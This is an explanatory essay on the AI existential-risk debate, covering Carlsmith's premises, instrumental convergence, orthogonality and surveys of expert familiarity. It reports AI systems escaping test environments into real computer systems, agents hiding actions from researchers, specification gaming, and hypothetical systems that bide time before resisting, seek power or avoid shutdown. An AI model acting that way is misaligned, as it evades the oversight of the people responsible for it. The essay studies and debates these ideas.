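# Do critics of AI existential risk know the theory, and is doubting it the same as doubting the systems?

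## The dispute and the four kinds of claim in it

Existential risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. People might use AI to design biological weapons, or AI systems might themselves escape human control. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) notes that the everyday word "doom" covers both. Most of the disagreement between believers and doubters is about loss of control. The core of the believers' theory is that very capable AI that pursues goals is likely, unless people specifically prevent it, to pursue aims its makers did not intend and to take control from people in doing so. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

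Warnings of this sort have been in print for years. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball mentions *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the argument stayed mostly among AI researchers and the forums around them until September 2026.

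### How the argument reached a mass audience

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did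 not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's larger audience to timing, because by September Americans had turned against the data centres that AI runs on and were ready to listen to a warning about AI. Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the process by which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true warnings as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.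 It probably does mean that many people heard the conclusion before any argument for it. The passages that Huamani and Axios quote describe a danger but don't explain why a machine would take control from its makers.

### The complaint and two replies to it

Defenders of the theory often complain that its critics picture an army of malicious robots, as in the *Terminator* films, and show that to be silly. The theory concerns a system that harms people because they stand in the way of something else it is pursuing, which requires no malice. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which explains the extinction warnings as a bid for investment, is weak evidence for the complaint, even though a still from *Terminator 2* heads the essay. Editors often choose the pictures, and one can suspect a company's motives without holding any view of the theory.

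Each side has complained about the other for some years. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), published after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, reported that people worried about uncontrollable AI felt their opponents answered them with pejoratives instead of serious arguments. It also reported the opposite complaint, that the worried camp had never described how AI would threaten humanity's existence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) makes the worried camp's complaint more personally, telling Pinker, a psychologist, of "a surprising amount of trouble conveying this argument".

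Some critics reply that they know the theory and reject it. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) attacks one of its central premises. Arepo, a user on LessWrong, a forum where many of the theory's defenders write, estimates having spent 200 to 300 hours on recent technical work in AI safety before writing it. Pinker has also clearly read some of what he rejects. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a long quotation from an extinction scenario, then discusses the odds given by the scenario's co-author.

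Other critics reply that the theory has not earned closer study. Ball argues that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) offer anxious readers a long list of books and articles, none by a defender of the theory, and describe their podcast's approach as "ridicule as praxis".

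It is hard for one critic to claim both that they have refuted the theory and that it isn't worth studying. A critic who claims a refutation can be tested on how well they state the theory. Accusing a critic who declines to study it of ignorance is mostly beside the point, since they have already admitted it, but they still have to show why studying it would waste their time. Scholars have also done little to sort the good objections from the bad. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) observes that scepticism on the subject has received little rigorous treatment in academic literature, despite the media coverage.

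### Four kinds of claim

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists seven questions on which people disagree, including whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether AI will soon do most of the economically useful tasks that people do now, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction. A person can answer yes to some of these and no to others, so two camps are too few to describe the dispute. It helps to sort claims by the evidence that could prove them wrong. Sorted this way, the four kinds that matter most are premises of the theory, forecasts, claims about capabilities, and findings about behaviour.

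A premise of the theory is a general statement about what capable, goal-directed systems would tend to do. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, gave one in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton says a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that nobody had meant that. But he thinks a system much smarter than people would often take control from them anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". Control would be a subgoal that the system had worked out for itself. This is a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining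 resources.

Because the premise describes a tendency, one obedient chatbot does not refute it, though a flaw in the reasoning would. Arepo tries to show such a flaw, arguing that the definition of instrumental convergence is too unclear to yield real predictions and may be beyond repair. Observation could also count against the premise, if highly capable systems with many different goals had real chances to gain control and rarely took them. Defenders may answer that the systems were not yet capable enough. That is a fair answer once or twice, but someone who gives it every time no longer treats the premise as open to evidence.

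A forecast is a statement about what will happen by some date or under some condition, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is one. Only later events can test a forecast, and they would test this one poorly. Suppose that one person puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 1%, and that humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is very weak evidence. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasts with intermediate dates are easier to test. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker quotes, has an AI release biological weapons in mid-2030, but readers can check the earlier steps as their dates pass.

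Other forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quotes the remark alongside the percentages, but his forecast can be tested only if people build superintelligence before alignment improves.

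A capability claim says what an existing AI system can do, and people can check it now. Alexander cites the strong claim that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An error in the proof would have refuted that claim at once, and so would evidence that people had supplied the decisive steps. Statements about what AI cannot do are also capability claims, and they can go out of date quickly. Alexander recalls critics pointing out, accurately, that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models, could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 could, so the criticism was a poor guide to later models.

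A behavioural finding records what an existing system did, in a test or in use. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during tests some of its models had escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic made a similar disclosure within about a week. Logs could refute such a finding by showing that the access never took place or that a person had directed it. More often, people accept the events and argue over how to describe them. Ma writes that in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents were instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they also learned to collaborate and hid what they did from researchers. By contrast, Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue" for dispelling the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped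 containment". Whether "escape" is the right word depends a good deal on what the instructions allowed.

A system's behaviour can show that it has a capability, but the absence of that behaviour doesn't show that it lacks the capability. For example, a system that never broke into a computer may have lacked the ability, the occasion or the instruction.

Coxon's posts mix several of these kinds of claim. The claim that AI will "soon" be able to hack anything is a forecast. The claim that everyone has witnessed the progress so far is a loose capability claim. The sentence that alarmed people most, about what the builders of AI earnestly believe, is a report about opinion inside companies, which is none of the four kinds. A confidential survey of the companies' staff could confirm or refute it, but even if it is true, it supports the forecast only to the extent that those people are good judges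 of the matter.

### Four combinations of belief

Someone can doubt the theory without doubting the systems, and the other way round, which makes four possible positions.

Hinton accepts both. He thinks an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, and in the same interview he cites the Hugging Face attack as something agents have already done. By November he was speaking of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

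Arepo doubts the theory but takes the systems seriously. Arepo discusses the Hugging Face attack as a real case, objects to using instrumental convergence to interpret it, and wants a "more grounded framework" for predicting what AI will do. Jerry Kaplan seems to hold a similar view. In an interview in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he rejects the prophecies of doom and separates what the rogue-agent incidents showed from what they did not. Pinker's position is harder to classify. He grants that an intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others", which allows for impressive machines, but Alexander accuses him of having underrated each new generation of them.

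Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts both the theory and the systems. She and her co-authors call the evidence for the doom scenarios thin, or "even nonexistent". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing the companies' warnings about the systems as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she goes further and denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies. She usually doubts what companies say about their products, which is broader and harder to check than disputing a particular test result.

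Someone can also consistently accept the theory and doubt the systems, because none of the theory's premises refers to a particular model or year. They could think today's language models are a dead end and still expect disaster from whatever succeeds them. The nearest thing to a real case came after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The launch had bugs, and many users felt the model was a step backward in daily use. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, this seemed to threaten the foundations of the doomers' case, but they carried on. Of the four positions, this one is the hardest to attribute to anyone with confidence, because the doomers are a group rather than a named person, and disappointment with one release is milder than doubt about the whole technology.

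People who hold the same position can still make different forecasts. A person can accept every premise and still put the risk low, because they expect people to prevent the outcome or expect no superintelligence for a long time. Hubinger's own figure, if it is not far above 10%, implies that survival through the decade is much more likely than not.

Some public remarks are too vague to classify. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected Coxon's warning by saying that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Michael thinks the alarm is overdone, but it isn't clear from this remark why. He may doubt that a superintelligence would seek control, that anyone will build one soon, or that present models do what their makers report, and each doubt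 would need different evidence.

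## What the theory says, premise by premise

Michael's remark could express doubts about different premises of the theory. A critic who knows the theory should be able to say which premise they reject and why the usual argument for it fails. Writers count the premises differently, but most versions need something like the six below.

No single text is the authoritative statement of the theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that Bostrom's book never carefully argues for its conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome, so a critic can read the most famous work on the subject without getting the whole argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is the fullest step-by-step version.

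### People can build AI much more capable than themselves

The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, roughly ten million times slower than the clock of a modern computer. Carlsmith infers that human ability is far from any hard limit, and that artificial systems free of these constraints could plan, learn and reason much better than people.

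The board game Go shows, on a small scale, that human level is not a natural stopping place for AI. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI existential risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But skill at Go gives nobody power over anything, and the theory requires AI that beats the best people at tasks that do confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion.

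Many critics dispute a stronger claim, that AI will improve itself in a runaway process: a system good at AI research builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Whether such a process speeds up depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose each round doubles the speed of research. If the next round needs four times as much research as the last, it takes twice as long, and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it takes three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. Some inputs are also hard to get faster. Carlsmith mentions computing power, data, and trial and error that has to wait for results from the physical world. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists doubts about technical feasibility among the ways to resist the theory, and cites his own separate work on them.

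Defenders can concede much of this, because the premise is only that very capable AI is possible, however suddenly it arrives. Carlsmith says he puts less weight on self-improvement than some earlier writers did. But the concession weakens their case, since a slower arrival gives people more time to notice and correct problems.

### Such AI will act on goals

Carlsmith uses "agency" to mean making and carrying out plans towards an objective, guided by a model of the world. His example is a person who wants to be in New York, so they buy a ticket, check the departure time and get up early to pack. He expects people to build AI that works this way because many valuable jobs seem to require it. Agency may also emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated, whether or not anyone wants it.

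An older, more abstract argument starts from inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they began, but poorer. To avoid such losses, an agent must behave as if it assigned consistent numerical values to outcomes and maximised the expected total. The argument's conclusion is that an advanced AI would therefore come to pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that consistency does not entail goal-directed behaviour, because almost any behaviour can be described as consistent with some set of values. For example, a machine that only twitches can be described as maximising the amount it twitches.

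Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts the logical point but defends the prediction by appealing to incentives instead. She argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, so an agent has some incentive to make its own consistent, and designers who select for success have an incentive to choose agents that waste less. These incentives could be weak or strong.

Gallow asks the more basic question of why an intelligent system needs desires at all. Existing machines do many things for us without wanting anything, except in a loose, metaphorical sense. Carlsmith takes seriously a similar possibility, that collections of specialised tools might do the valuable work with no planning agent among them. Companies already build and sell AI agents, so it is hard to maintain that nobody will want them. But the theory is mostly about agents with lasting goals of their own, and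 an agent that carries out an instruction for an afternoon is still some way from that.

### Intelligence does not fix the goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his examples include a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis contradicts what people often assume, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise, or would at least see that a stupid goal is pointless.

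The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that such skill can serve almost any end. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

An informed critic may reply that the theory uses "intelligence" in a broad sense to argue that AI is dangerous and in a narrow sense to argue that its goals could be strange. On this view, an AI could take control from humanity only if it could think well about anything, which would seem to include whether a goal such as counting sand is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for a chess computer, which cannot consider any other goal, but a chess computer does not threaten humanity.

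In Bostrom's account, an agent may be able to think about its goal, and even conclude that other minds would find it absurd, without being moved to change it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a powerful system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Carlsmith gives the simpler example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win.

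The orthogonality thesis is also modest, since it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence and particular goals could still go together in practice. Gallow adds that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all conceivable desires. If the thesis is true, we can't count on intelligence alone to make AI good, but which goals an actual system will have remains an open question.

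### Training does not reliably produce the intended goals

Developers of present-day AI search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing its goals line by line. Carlsmith points out that they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives of the system they find.

This can go wrong because the measure itself is faulty. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

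Training can also go wrong when the measure is sound, because a system may learn a different goal that earns the same score during training. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts these results but disputes how far they go. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for concern. The theory needs a system that would accept human disempowerment for the sake of some other goal, because it gives too little weight to the first or too much to the second. He argues that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to that, and that many involve very simple systems. A language model trained on text about nearly everything can interpret what people mean far better. He gave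 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to experiment on. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Defenders reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Hinton accepts in his carbon dioxide example that a really smart system would know that nobody meant it to get rid of people. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about its goals, because a system that understood people well but had terrible goals would give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

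His point about the toy examples still holds. The key-collecting agent shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but it gives very little evidence of how wrong the goals of a much more capable system would be. The better support for this premise is that developers cannot reliably check what goal a system has learned.

### Most goals favour staying in operation and gaining resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take care. He later reduced the idea to a sentence about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while switched off. It would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents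 Have Universal Drives* (2013).

Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He names five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, keeping the goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might still seek more resources. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep checking if using the resources had no downside for it and no other action served its goal better.

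Critics sometimes take the chess example to be about existing chess programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, reads Omohundro this way. It takes him to mean that a computer with the goal of winning at chess would threaten anything in its way, and it treats the idea as a fantasy. Whatever Omohundro meant, Carlsmith's argument concerns only systems whose model of the world includes the effects of gaining power over people, and a chess program has no such model.

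Gallow and Thorstad have a more serious complaint, that Bostrom goes from saying certain things would be useful to many agents to concluding that many agents will pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad also distinguishes a third claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theory needs this third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor.

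One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost. Bostrom imagines self-copying space probes that could gather the resources of other star systems once the first was launched, so even a slight use for those resources would justify launching it. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying that costs would be low assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

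Gallow also tests the thesis formally. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires as a function that assigns every possible world a number, higher for worlds she prefers. He picks the function at random, gives her a choice among *n* actions, and asks whether any kind of action has a better than 1/*n* chance of being the rational one. He finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards actions that leave her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the milk.

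A small example shows what defenders can still take from this. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second lets the agent choose among three. If its desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it picks the second door three times in four. The agent is biased toward the second door even though, given any two outcomes, it is equally likely to prefer either. If the first door stands for being switched off, most agents with random desires avoid it, and 99 in 100 do when the second door offers 99 outcomes.

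But nothing behind the second door requires taking anything away from people. Gallow stresses that preferring to have more choices later differs from preferring power in the ordinary sense, and he concludes that the biases he finds support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best. He reasonably asks anyone who objects to his picking desires at random to say which other distribution they have in mind. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, whose author wrote a doctorate on the subject, similarly challenges the theory's defenders, arguing that nobody can predict bad outcomes without taking a stance on how AI will tend to select plans.

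Arepo calls the definition murky and also argues that the thesis is a sweeping prediction made before there was any evidence, and that such predictions have a poor record. That record can lower one's confidence in the thesis, but it doesn't show where the thesis goes wrong. The charge of murkiness is only partly fair now, because Gallow and Thorstad have both stated precise versions. But the versions they find plausible are too weak to support the theory, and the one that is strong enough has not been proved. How dangerous a real system would be therefore depends largely on the goals training has given it, which brings the dispute back to the previous premise.

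### People might fail to correct such a system

Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI would be worse than an ordinary technical failure because it would work against the people trying to stop it. He contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such an AI might, for example, behave well for years after its release because open resistance was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

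Competition could make matters worse. If the safer way of building AI costs more or yields a weaker system, careful developers fall behind careless ones. Carlsmith doubts that countries would coordinate well enough to prevent this, and compares the problem to climate change.

However, a system that sought power would still face many obstacles to getting it, and Carlsmith lists many of them himself. A rogue system would have to hide from companies and governments looking for it, and break through computer defences that had also improved. If it needed more chips than it could steal or rent, making them would require a factory that costs billions of dollars. People also restrict technologies, whether after accidents or on ethical grounds. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known disasters, and human cloning has remained off limits mainly for ethical reasons.

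A critic can add that institutions usually adopt new technology slowly, and that they decide how much authority to give it. A bank or an army can limit what an AI has access to without first determining the AI's goals. If institutions in general can do this, people could stay in control even though training remains unreliable.

The reply is mostly that if AI takes over the work of improving AI, its abilities could grow faster than institutions learn from their mistakes. Gradual progress would not guarantee safety either, because people might see the failures getting worse and have no remedy that still works on more capable systems. Carlsmith thinks correction could well succeed but could also fail. Slow adoption is a reason for lower estimates of the risk, but it protects people only while they withhold authority from AI systems, and competition gives them reasons to stop withholding it.

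### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
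| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

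The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the six figures in the paper are still those from 2021.

He warns readers not to trust the numbers too much. Low and high probabilities for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also admits that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

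Carlsmith's reasons for the two 40% figures are more informative than the total. On the third premise, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the defeat of humanity.

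### The near-certain version

Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger and other colleagues separately from the book, summarizes the argument. It says that AI has no ceiling at human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. They conclude that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

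Part of the gap between this and Carlsmith's 5% arises because this claim assumes the systems are built, while his figure allows for the chance that nobody builds them by 2070. If his first two premises, which cover whether people can and would want to build them, are assumed true, his estimate rises to about 10%. The comparison is rough because his systems need not be superintelligent, but a large disagreement remains.

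Much of the dispute is about how close to perfect an AI's goals must be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a critique of one of the central arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith argues that an AI with thoroughly alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers can fail to give AI human values and still avoid disaster, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that failure is very likely fatal once the system is superintelligent.

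The near-certain version is much easier to weaken. If four premises each have a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. Yudkowsky objects to such calculations in general. He argues that people who split a claim into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability, and so talk themselves out of the conclusion, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Still, showing that extinction is far from certain would rebut *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but not Carlsmith's estimate. Gallow's paper mainly challenges the claim that catastrophe is the default, while Thorstad addresses Carlsmith's argument directly.

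### What the theory does not claim

The premises require a system that plans and models the world accurately, but it doesn't have to be conscious or feel anything. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" partly because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

The theory also doesn't require a system to be malicious, as its defenders often have to point out, or to enjoy ruling over people. Bostrom's sand-counter would take control only because doing so would help it count, and Carlsmith thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

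Even the most pessimistic defenders do not say disaster is inevitable. Bensinger and colleagues believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

The theory also sets no date. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, but he says the main arguments do not depend on any particular period.

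## How many AI researchers know the theory, and whether learning it changes minds

Pollsters have often asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, but have hardly ever asked whether they know the argument for expecting one. People can estimate the probability of extinction without knowing any of the theory's premises. The main attempt to measure knowledge as well as opinion is a small study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and what they believed, and tested whether reading about the subject changed their answers.

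### What AI experts say they know

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Among those who gave their occupation, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were AI safety researchers. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people but not 111, so there were probably 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers.

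Respondents rated their knowledge of four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. In the results for the safety terms below, the middle column is the remainder after subtracting the two figures Field gives.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
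|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

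At least 37% of the experts in this survey had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The true share is higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, and people usually repeat that figure.

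Even so, most of these experts did not know one of the theory's central terms, and 70% of the academics had at most heard of it. But specialists often don't know the terms of a neighbouring specialty, or even of their own. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

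A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Some had probably worked this out from an example or picked it up in conversation. The wording may have put off a few people who knew the theory well, since Bostrom avoids the word "drive". Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so nobody checked whether those who claimed to know the term could explain it.

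The groups differed most over how seriously to take the risk. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. All of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so that group probably had only seven people.

Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that the loudest warnings go too far and still want people working on the problem.

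The answers also show that some experts accept part of the theory while doubting the systems. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Since 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to have self-preservation drives, at least 24% of respondents expected these drives without agreeing that present methods can produce AGI. Self-preservation is only one premise of the theory, however, and some of these respondents may have been neutral about present methods rather than doubtful.

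### Whether ignorance explains the doubt

The survey results are only weak evidence that people doubt the theory because they have never learned it, though defenders of the theory could cite them for that claim. Field suggests that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that shows that about 5% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. With roughly 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. A defender can fairly reply that people judge their own knowledge badly, and that this noise makes a real correlation look smaller.

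Field also reports that 29% of respondents familiar with instrumental convergence agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people (21% of 111) were familiar with the concept, so the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

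The result for scalable oversight is harder to dismiss. Only 15% of those familiar with the term agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. That 26-point gap is about three times its standard error, but the safety researchers account for some of it. If there were seven of them, their average of 1.29 on this statement means that none of them agreed. If all seven also knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21% and cut the gap to 20 points, a little under twice its standard error.

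Even a large gap would not show that knowing the theory makes people more concerned, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make a career of it. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts in 2012–2014 about the chance of an existential catastrophe. People working in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields said about 20%, and people in ordinary technical research said about 7%. The first group may have known the arguments better, or they may have chosen their field because such arguments already seemed plausible to them.

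Critics could use the same reasoning against the defenders. In Field's sample, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Concluding that they worry because they don't understand how AI works would be just as weak an inference, for the same reasons.

A much larger survey gives little sign that unfamiliarity drives the doubt. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They also asked how much each person had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, reports that the median was still 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". People who had thought about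 it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Thinking about the subject isn't the same as learning the theory, but if ignorance were the main source of doubt, the groups' answers would probably differ more clearly.

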